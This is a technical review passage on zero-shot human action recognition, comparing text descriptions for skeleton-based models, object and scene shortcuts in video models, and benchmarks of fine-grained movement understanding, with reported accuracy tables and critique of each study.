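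The encoders usually learn from the seen classes of one such collection, so their training recordings are easy to check. *SCALE* (2026) defines an unseen action as one whose class is absent from the training recordings, and uses text as the only supervision for it. The text encoder makes it harder to tell whether an activity is unseen. Many systems turn descriptions into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. CLIP was not trained on joint coordinates, but its vectors for "typing" and "writing" may reflect what the two look like in photographs.

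The encoder treats the joints as a network connected by bones and produces a feature vector $F_{t,v}$ for each frame $t$ and joint $v$. To match a whole-action description, the system averages these vectors over all $T$ frames and $V$ joints:

$$g = \frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} F_{t,v}.$$

A learned layer converts $g$ to the same length as the text vectors, and the system chooses the class whose description is most similar. For body-part descriptions, it can average over one group of joints at a time, such as the arms, and compare each average with a phrase about that part. PURLS (2024) matches text and movement at both levels.

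### Whole-action and body-part descriptions

Body-part descriptions might seem better for such data because they describe what the joints do. *Zero-Shot Skeleton-Based Action Recognition With Prototype-Guided Feature Alignment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) compares four kinds of text in the same system, using Sentence-BERT, a text encoder trained without images. The table gives average accuracy over three random splits of each collection, with five unseen classes in NTU-60 and ten in NTU-120.

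| Text for "drink water" | NTU-60 | NTU-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 65.17 | 57.56 |
| Body parts ("head tilts back slightly", "hand grasps cup") | 75.65 | 52.73 |
| Whole action (taking in water by mouth to quench thirst) | 80.45 | 60.22 |
| Joint movements only, with no mention of objects | 77.25 | 62.22 |

Whole-action descriptions beat body-part descriptions by 4.8 points on NTU-60 and 7.5 on NTU-120, although the whole-action description of drinking includes almost nothing about how the body moves. On NTU-120, body-part descriptions did worse than the class name alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the body-part descriptions are too similar to one another. For example, those for putting on and taking off a shoe differ only in the phrase about the foot.

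A later measurement supports this explanation. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting the Difference, Grounding the Evidence*, used CLIP's text encoder to find the description that best matched each class name. With the body-part descriptions, it found the right one for 6.7% of the classes in NTU-60 and 7.5% in NTU-120. With the descriptions from PURLS, it found the right one for 36.7% of the classes in both datasets.

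However, the ranking of the four kinds of text may depend on which language model writes them. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the whole-action descriptions. When MiniCPM3, a much smaller language model, wrote them, accuracy fell to 71.60% on NTU-60 and 52.29% on NTU-120. These drops are larger than the gaps between whole-action and body-part text. On NTU-120, descriptions of joint movements gave higher accuracy than whole-action ones when ChatGPT wrote both, but lower accuracy when DeepSeek-V3 wrote both.

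Zhou and colleagues also compared a single vector for the whole body with a single vector for the text, so their result does not show that matching part by part is a bad idea. Zhu, Rahmani and colleagues found that using body parts helps if the system compares recordings with one another (*Boosting Skeleton-based Zero-Shot Action Recognition with Training-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025). Their method, Skeleton-Cache, stores up to eight test recordings for each unseen class, choosing those an existing system labelled most confidently. It then compares each new recording with the stored ones, using the whole body, four body parts and three phases of the movement.

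On the NTU-120 split with 24 unseen classes, adding Skeleton-Cache to PURLS raised accuracy from 52.01% to 53.57% using only the whole body, 56.07% using only the body parts, and 56.83% using all eight comparisons. GPT-4o chose the weight of each comparison for each action, so that legs count for more in "kicking". With equal weights, accuracy was 54.37%, lower than with body parts alone and GPT-4o's weights.

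Skeleton-Cache and the full version of Zhou and colleagues' system both use unlabelled test recordings. The latter labels all the test recordings once, averages the most confident ones in each class, and replaces the text vectors with these averages. With this transductive step, accuracy rose from 80.45% to 93.17% on NTU-60, from 60.22% to 71.38% on NTU-120 and from 78.34% to 87.80% on PKU-MMD.

Body-joint datasets can also have overlapping classes. Zhou and colleagues trained their system on 55 NTU-60 classes, tested it on five PKU-MMD classes, and reached 94.73%, higher than when they trained it on PKU-MMD itself. They suggest that the larger training set helped. But both datasets contain everyday actions, so the 55 training classes may have included some of the test actions.

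### Results with more unseen classes

In November 2026, Zhu, Ding and colleagues addressed the problem of similar descriptions with a method called CRAFT. It gives a language model (GPT-5.6) the name of an action and the names most similar to it, and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. The phrase "both hands move repeatedly in front of the torso" fits both clapping and rubbing one's hands. A CRAFT description would instead specify that the hands repeatedly approach and separate in clapping, and that they stay close together in rubbing. CRAFT scores each phrase by its similarity to the correct class name minus its similarity to the similar names, then selects high-scoring phrases that don't repeat one another. It also trains a module to look for the described features in the joint data.

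Zhu and colleagues added CRAFT to five existing systems and tested each on eight splits. Accuracy rose in all 40 cases, by 5.4 points on average. The table shows the results for Flora, another system from 2026.

| Collection | Seen/unseen classes | Chance | Flora | Flora with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60 | 55/5 | 20.0 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| NTU-60 | 48/12 | 8.3 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| NTU-60 | 40/20 | 5.0 | 31.1 | 35.1 |
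| NTU-60 | 30/30 | 3.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| NTU-120 | 110/10 | 10.0 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| NTU-120 | 96/24 | 4.2 | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| NTU-120 | 80/40 | 2.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
| NTU-120 | 60/60 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 32.5 |

Accuracy is near 90% with five candidate actions and about a third with 60, which is still almost 20 times chance. It falls both because there are more candidates to choose from and because a split with more unseen classes leaves fewer for training. Accuracy also depends on which actions are unseen, as Flora scored higher with 30 unseen classes than with 20.

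CRAFT's descriptions also depend on the list of candidate actions, since the language model writes them to distinguish each unseen action from the others on the list. The model uses only the actions' names, which every zero-shot system has. But adding another action later could require rewriting the descriptions of the actions most similar to it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested generalised recognition on four of the splits:

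| Split | Unseen accuracy, unseen labels only | Unseen accuracy, all labels | Seen accuracy, all labels | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, 55/5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| NTU-60, 48/12 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
| NTU-120, 110/10 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| NTU-120, 96/24 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 56.2 |

Flora with CRAFT scores 5.9 to 12.4 points lower on unseen actions when the seen labels remain possible answers, even after correction for the bias towards them. Its accuracies on seen and unseen actions are much closer than those in the video results on TruZe, but the systems and actions differ too much to say why.

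### Objects that the joints cannot show

Typing is hard to recognise from joint data too, because someone typing and someone writing on paper sit in much the same posture and make small hand movements, and the recording shows neither the keyboard nor the pen. *SkeletonContext* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless includes objects and places in its text descriptions, which follow a template, such as "In office, hand uses pen to write on paper". During training, the system hides the place, the tool and the target of the action, and a language model has to fill them in using the joint features. The encoder thus learns which movements tend to go with which objects, so at test time it can predict "keyboard" or "pen" from the movement alone.

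On NTU-60 with five unseen classes, the full system reached 89.6%, the best result for that split in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Without the fill-in task it reached 86.4%, so context seems to have added 3.2 points. But filling in only the place gave 84.4%, only the tool 85.6% and only the target 85.1%, all lower than with no fill-in task. Wang and colleagues conclude that objects matter more than places. That conclusion is weak because the split has only five unseen classes and the differences are about one point.

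CRAFT provides a second test, on PURLS. It sorts its descriptions into seven groups chosen mainly for information about movement and three chosen for context, such as objects and places. With 12 unseen classes, removing the context groups lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 51.2%, and removing the movement groups lowered it to 38.0%. With 24 unseen classes, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 51.6% without the context groups and to 42.6% without the movement groups. Movement matters more in total, but it also has more groups. With 24 unseen classes, the average loss per group removed was larger for context (4.0 points) than for movement (3.0). The two kinds of information also overlap, because every description in CRAFT mentions both a movement and its context.

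Mentioning objects seems to help, though not in every comparison. On NTU-120, Zhou and colleagues' descriptions of joint movements, which left out objects altogether, beat the whole-action descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. Mentioning objects may help because objects affect how people move, since holding a pen differs from pressing keys. Or the object words may simply move the text vectors for two similar actions further apart, whether or not the joints contain any evidence of the object. Giving actions the wrong objects, such as a spoon for writing and a comb for typing, would help to distinguish these explanations, because the text vectors would still be far apart but the objects would no longer fit the movements.

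## Recognising objects and scenes in place of the movement

Unlike recordings of body joints, ordinary video shows objects such as a keyboard or a pen, so a model can often name an action without using the movement. An object shortcut is the prediction of a verb from the object or scene rather than the movement. Researchers also call this tendency static bias, because a single frame would contain the same evidence.

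Objects are often good evidence of an activity. A kayak is a sensible reason to answer "kayaking", and Jain and colleagues deliberately used objects as attributes. But objects can mislead a model when several actions share them. Suppose 90% of the training clips with a drawer show someone opening it, and 10% show someone closing it. A model that answers "open" for every drawer is right on 90% of the drawer clips in a test set with the same mix, so it seems to recognise opening even though it gets every closing clip wrong.

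Common benchmarks contain a lot of this kind of evidence. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) tested a standard video model, TimeSformer, on UCF101 after training it on all the classes. Its accuracy was 91.8% on the original videos. When they erased the people and filled in the background, accuracy was still about 64%, or 69.2% of the original figure. When they pasted the people onto the background of a different action, accuracy was 19.6%, and about a third of the errors named the background's action. Edited videos look odd, which probably accounts for some of that second drop but can't explain how the model recognised so many actions without the people.

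The setting can identify a class in a particular dataset even if recognising that class should in principle require motion. Kobayashi and colleagues selected 13 UCF101 classes that people find hard to recognise without several frames. With only these classes, the model kept 79.4% of its accuracy when the people in the videos were removed.

Recognising objects and scenes can raise zero-shot scores. If a class description mentions a piano, a vision-language model can find the right clips by detecting pianos. But this doesn't help distinguish a new activity from other candidates with the same objects and setting, and it gives the wrong answer when a clip shows the objects without the action.

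In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) tested the second case with 3,549 clips that show the usual people, objects and setting of a UCF101 action but not the action itself, such as a person who holds a marker at a whiteboard and doesn't write. Each question had 11 options, including the missing action. Most of the models scored above 90% on separate clips that showed the action, but between 20% and 35% on the clips without it. The best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, scored 96.0% with the action and 51.5% without it. Qwen2.5-VL improved with size on the clips without the action, scoring 19.8%, 25.1% and 45.7% with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Written reasoning before the answer helped one model and hurt another. Some of these errors may come from a general tendency to accept whatever a question suggests, rather than from relying on objects.

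### Changing only the verb

The early evidence came from tests in which the right and wrong answers differed by one word. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, collected 48,000 image-sentence pairs covering 421 verbs. For a sentence about a girl lying on grass, a non-matching image might show a girl sitting on grass, a puppy lying on grass, or a girl lying on a beach. Their main model, trained on three million captioned web images, rejected 52.4% of the images with the wrong object, 39.5% of those with the wrong subject and only 27.8% of those with the wrong verb, while random answers would have rejected half. All seven versions of the model did worst on verbs, and the rarity of the words in the training captions did not explain this.

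Momeni, Caron and colleagues (2023), in *Verbs in Action*, found the same weakness with video. CLIP chose the right caption out of five for 91.1% of clips when the wrong captions came from other videos. When one of the wrong captions was the right caption with a different verb, accuracy fell to 64.1%. They trained a CLIP-based model on captioned videos, using a language model to write extra wrong captions that changed only the verb. This raised accuracy on the harder test to 80.5%. The same training without the emphasis on verbs reached 72.0%, so that emphasis accounted for about half of the gain. A language model also wrote the wrong captions in the test, so the trained model may have learned something about how such captions sound. On Kinetics-400, which uses ordinary class labels, the emphasis on verbs added only 2.4 points.

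The extra captions could also create hubs. An early version matched many clips of curling hair to "brushing hair", because training had presented "curling hair" as a wrong answer far more often than as a right one. Momeni and colleagues largely fixed this by balancing how often each phrase appeared as a right answer and as a wrong one.

### Familiar verbs and objects in new pairs

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the shortcut in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, using clips where the verb and the object are both familiar and only the pair is new. For example, a model might train on clips of opening drawers, opening boxes and closing boxes, then be tested on a clip of someone closing a drawer. This should be easier than recognising an unseen verb, since training includes labelled examples of closing. If a model can't recognise closing when the object changes from a box to a drawer, there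 is less reason to expect it to recognise closing from a description alone.

Ahn and colleagues' main collection, Sth-com, has 79,000 clips with 161 verbs and 248 objects. These could form 39,928 verb-object pairs, but the collection covers only 12.8% of them. They argue that the shortcut arises because the training data contain few pairs, a small number of which dominate, and because objects are easier to learn than verbs.

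To test the second cause alone, they chose ten verbs and ten objects with clips of all 100 pairs, so knowing the object did not help predict the verb. A network trained from random weights learned the objects faster than the verbs and reached higher accuracy on them.

They then did the reverse and tied each verb to a particular object in training. After further training on these clips, CLIP still recognised the objects in new verb-object pairs, but its accuracy on the verbs fell below chance. With ten verbs, each tied to its own object, random guessing is right 10% of the time. A model that always answers with the object's usual verb is never right on a new pair, because the object now comes with a different verb. Accuracy below chance is therefore a sign of this shortcut and not just of poor learning. The same trend appeared in networks with random starting weights, so CLIP's earlier training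 was not the only cause. Real collections tie verbs to objects less strictly than this one.

For ordinary training data, Ahn and colleagues measure how often errors fall back on familiar pairs. Their False Seen Prediction (FSP) rate uses only clips of new pairs:

$$\text{FSP} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that are seen pairs}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

Another rate, False Co-occurrence Prediction (FCP), counts only the wrong answers that are frequent pairs. A pair is frequent if its number of training clips is more than one standard deviation above the average.

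They applied both measures to C2C, a strong earlier method, with CLIP as the encoder. During training on Sth-com, FSP rose from 53% to 63% and FCP from 26% to 29%. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over all possible pairs, at most 13% of them would be seen pairs. Some excess is reasonable even without a shortcut, because seen pairs tend to be the plausible ones. People open drawers, for example, but seldom fold them. The rise during training is more worrying, as is the fact that many of these errors had the right object but the wrong verb. C2C also produced almost the same verb features for a clip played forwards and backwards, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, so it is not surprising that it confused folding with unfolding.

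### Training against the shortcut

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, RCORE, has one part for each cause. The first part creates examples of missing verb-object pairs by blending a still frame from a clip with a different object into the moving regions of a clip. If the original clip shows someone closing a box and the still frame shows a drawer, the result counts partly as "close drawer". Training then pushes the new pair's score above those of frequent pairs that share its verb or object.

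The second part makes the verb features depend on the order of the frames. Let $f$ be the verb features of a clip and $f_{\text{rev}}$ those of the same clip reversed, and let $p_m$ be the probability of verb $m$ when the frames are in random order. Training reduces

$$\frac{f \cdot f_{\text{rev}}}{\|f\|\,\|f_{\text{rev}}\|} + \sum_m p_m \log p_m .$$

The first term is small when forward and reversed clips have different features. The second is smallest when all verbs are equally probable, so it penalises a confident answer from shuffled frames. These terms suit "open" and "close" well, but make less sense for shaking a bottle, which looks much the same in either direction, or for holding one, which is recognisable from shuffled frames.

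The table gives accuracy in per cent when every possible pair is a candidate. EK100-com, a second collection, contains kitchen clips filmed from the cook's point of view. InternVideo2 is an encoder already trained on video.

| Collection and encoder | Method | Verb, new pairs | Whole pair, seen | Whole pair, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com, CLIP | C2C | 54.4 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| Sth-com, CLIP | RCORE | 59.0 | 45.0 | 33.9 |
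| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | C2C | 63.3 | 51.5 | 39.5 |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | RCORE | 66.7 | 50.2 | 44.0 |
| EK100-com, CLIP | C2C | 49.6 | 42.7 | 21.6 |
| EK100-com, CLIP | RCORE | 54.3 | 39.7 | 28.4 |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | C2C | 57.0 | 47.3 | 30.3 |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | RCORE | 59.8 | 41.0 | 37.3 |

RCORE raised accuracy on new pairs by 3.8 to 7.0 points. It lowered accuracy on seen pairs each time, by up to 6.3 points, as one would expect if the shortcut had been helping there. With CLIP on Sth-com, FSP fell to 44% by the end of training. RCORE also made fewer errors, so the share of all new-pair clips labelled as a seen pair fell from about 44% to 29%.

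On Sth-com, the second part alone added 3.8 points on new pairs. The first part alone added 3.1 but lost 4.2 points on seen pairs. Together they added 5.0 points on the validation clips. Using a better encoder helped more than either part. Replacing CLIP with InternVideo2 raised C2C's accuracy on new pairs by 9.5 points, although when the model was wrong, it still often predicted a seen pair.

Earlier studies mostly missed the problem because they limited the possible answers to pairs in the test set and used the test labels to correct the bias towards seen pairs. Under those conditions, RCORE's harmonic mean on Sth-com is only 0.4 points above C2C's.

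### Assembly work and the shortcut from verb to object

Models do not always recognise verbs less accurately than objects. Li and Xiao (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Generalization*, tested new verb-object pairs in three video datasets of people assembling things. They compared one encoder that learns both verbs and objects with two encoders that learn them separately. The last two columns of the table give the share of new-pair clips in which only the verb or only the object was wrong.

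| Collection | Verbs / objects | New pairs, shared encoder | New pairs, separate encoders | Only object wrong | Only verb wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MECCANO | 12 / 23 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 33.5 | 26.2 |
| HAViD | 11 / 29 | 7.9 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 12.9 |
| IMPACT | 22 / 18 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 |

Separate encoders were about three to eight times as accurate as a shared encoder on new verb-object pairs. On seen pairs, their accuracies differed by no more than about four points, so the shared encoder had learned the training actions well enough, but it had learned each verb together with its usual objects. Two encoders also have more weights than one, but most of the advantage remained when Li and Xiao froze half of each encoder so that both designs had the same number of trainable weights.

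Errors were more common on whichever half of the verb-object pair had more labels. In MECCANO and HAViD that was the object, and in IMPACT, which has more verbs than objects, it was the verb. Li and Xiao conclude that vocabulary size matters, not whether the labels are verbs or objects. Three datasets are weak evidence for a rule, since they also differ in their parts, tools and camera angles. Ahn and colleagues' results only partly fit it. Sth-com has far more objects than verbs, yet with C2C and CLIP the accuracy on new pairs was slightly higher for objects (56.1%) than for verbs (54.4%).

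The two studies agree more closely that learning verbs and objects together hurt the recognition of both in new pairs. In all three assembly collections, it hurt object recognition more. A model that has seen someone tighten only bolts may predict "bolt" whenever it detects tightening. The "object shortcut" is therefore one direction of a broader tendency to rely on familiar pairs. This direction matters most for zero-shot verb recognition, because the objects are usually familiar and the verb is not.

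A lack of examples is also partly responsible. In all three collections, models were best at recognising new pairs whose verb and object were both common in training.

### Movement with the appearance removed

Another way to test for static bias is to remove everything static from the video. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, tested people and models on two kinds of video that keep only the movement. In both, software estimates how each part of the original picture moves between frames, then applies that movement to random noise or scattered dots. The noise videos come from a collection by Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), and Kumar and Giese added the dot videos. A single frame shows almost nothing, but the figure appears when the video plays.

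The study used five actions from UCF101: push-ups, pull-ups, swings, lunges and jumping jacks. Twenty-two people saw four labelled, ordinary videos of each action. The models were pretrained on Kinetics and then trained on 409 ordinary videos. The actions were therefore seen classes, and only the kind of video was new. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance at 20%.

| | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Moving dots |
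|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| MViTv2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| SlowFast | 90.9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| Two-pathway model | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| Its image pathway alone | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| Its motion pathway alone | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

MViTv2, a standard video model, made no errors on the ordinary videos but scored close to chance on the dots. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise a push-up from the movement. Kumar and Giese built the two-pathway model. One pathway receives the images, and the other receives only the estimated motion, with a filter that suppresses motion unlike that of its surroundings. Without the filter, accuracy on the dots fell to 33.5%, so a separate motion input is not enough to match human performance.

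The comparison favours people in some ways, because they had watched bodies move all their lives and had already seen the ordinary versions of the test clips. The standard models may also use movement in ordinary video but fail to extract it from noise, which is unlike anything in their training. Still, the motion pathway got most of the way to human accuracy without training on noise or dots, so the clips did contain usable information about movement.

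### Whether a definition is enough

A dictionary or a language model can describe an unseen action accurately, but the video model still has to recognise the movement described. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this, with 5,000 clips of 1,000 specialised actions from 37 fields such as figure skating, crochet and neurological examinations. The wrong answers are similar to the right one. For example, a put-back dunk is an alternative to an alley-oop dunk, so recognising a basketball court and a hoop isn't enough to choose between them.

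The table gives percentage accuracy on four-option and yes–no questions. For the last column, the model or person first saw three example clips of the action.

| | Four options | Yes–no | Yes–no, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0 | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| Non-expert people | 68.5 | 69.1 | 82.7 |

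These scores date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. The human figures for yes–no questions are majority votes among three people who had a definition of the action. If their errors were independent, a vote that is right 69% of the time would require each person to be right only about 63% of the time. So the best models were already ahead of a typical non-expert who had read a definition, but behind people who had also seen examples.

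Defining the actions helped the models little, and the proprietary ones least. Yadav and colleagues infer that the models have already learned what the actions are but have trouble connecting that knowledge to fine details of movement. This is plausible for the large models, because language models with web access helped write the definitions. It is less certain for small models, which might not have learned the actions and might also fail to use the definitions. Testing the models on the actions without video would distinguish these explanations. Giving them the definition of a different action would show whether they use the text at all, much as random words did for CLIP.

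The visual tests support the same conclusion. The existing open models did only slightly better with the whole video than with its middle frame alone, so they made little use of movement. The GPT models gained more from the full video. Giving GPT-5.4 more frames per second helped very little, even for sports, so its remaining errors don't seem to come mainly from missing frames.

If the difficulty lies in linking words to movement, examples should help more than words, and for people they did. A definition raised their accuracy by 4.5 points, from 64.6% to 69.1%. Three clips without a definition raised it to 78.8%, about three times the gain. Adding clips to the definition raised accuracy by a further 13.6 points. Words leave out much of what a movement looks like, even for readers who have bodies and know how to use them. This limits any method based on descriptions, however good the descriptions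 are.

The models gained only 2.9 points on average from the three clips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4.8. Training worked better. Yadav and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B, a small open model, on about 162,000 automatically labelled clips of specialised actions, and its accuracy on the four-option questions rose from 42.0% to 53.5%. A small model can therefore learn to link the names to the movements. But this is not evidence of zero-shot recognition, because the training clips came from searches for the same actions, so the model had seen many of those actions in training.

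The large models seem to be limited mainly by how well they link words to movements, and only slightly by whether they know the words. The scores by category fit this, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 94.1% on food but 58.6% on dance, and Qwen3-VL-8B reaching 74.5% and 32.7%. As Yadav and colleagues point out, an air fryer is enough to identify air-frying, and few plausible wrong answers also involve one. But two different dance steps can be performed by the same dancer, in the same clothes and on the same floor. Training on clips raised Molmo2-4B's score on dance from 30.3% to 52.0% but lowered its score on food from 74.7% to 69.4%.

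### Which actions are hardest

Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineBench*, found a similar divide in everyday actions. They used existing human annotations to write 199,420 four-option questions about people in 64 film excerpts of 15 minutes each. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the better models, all of which are now fairly old. The first two models listed were tested on only seven of the excerpts.

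| Model | Handling objects | Body movement | Interaction between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.3 | 75.9 | 68.7 |
| InternVL-2.5 (8B) | 78.1 | 66.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.8 |

Every model did best when the action involved an object. Models that rely on objects would be expected to show this pattern, but the questions may also differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL scored 43.5% without any video, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of the options partly reveals the answers. If it reveals more in the questions about objects, the true gap between the categories is smaller than measured.

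Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy also fell in crowds, from 71.7% with two people in view to 53.4% with ten or more. The model has to find "the second person from the left" before it can judge what that person is doing. Faure and colleagues tried supplying the person's position and a written description of the frames, which added 8.3 points for the smallest model but only 0.9 for Qwen2.5-VL.

The hardest actions to recognise may be small body movements with no object to help identify them. *MA-Bench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 clips of movements such as shaking the head, taken from psychological interviews. The clips average about two seconds, and the setting is nearly the same in all of them. Random guessing would average 39.1% across the six kinds of question. Of the 23 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best without special training, at 50.7%, and many scored within a few points of guessing.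 Some models may have scored lower because they received only eight frames per clip and had to answer without reasoning first, although 16 frames did not help Qwen3-VL-8B.

The models failed most clearly on the order of movements. The best one scored 57.3% on yes–no questions about which movement came first or what followed it, where chance is 50%. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on another 20,510 clips with detailed captions, and its score for naming the part of the body involved rose from 32.2% to 47.9%, but its score on the order of movements rose only from 47.9% to 50.0%.
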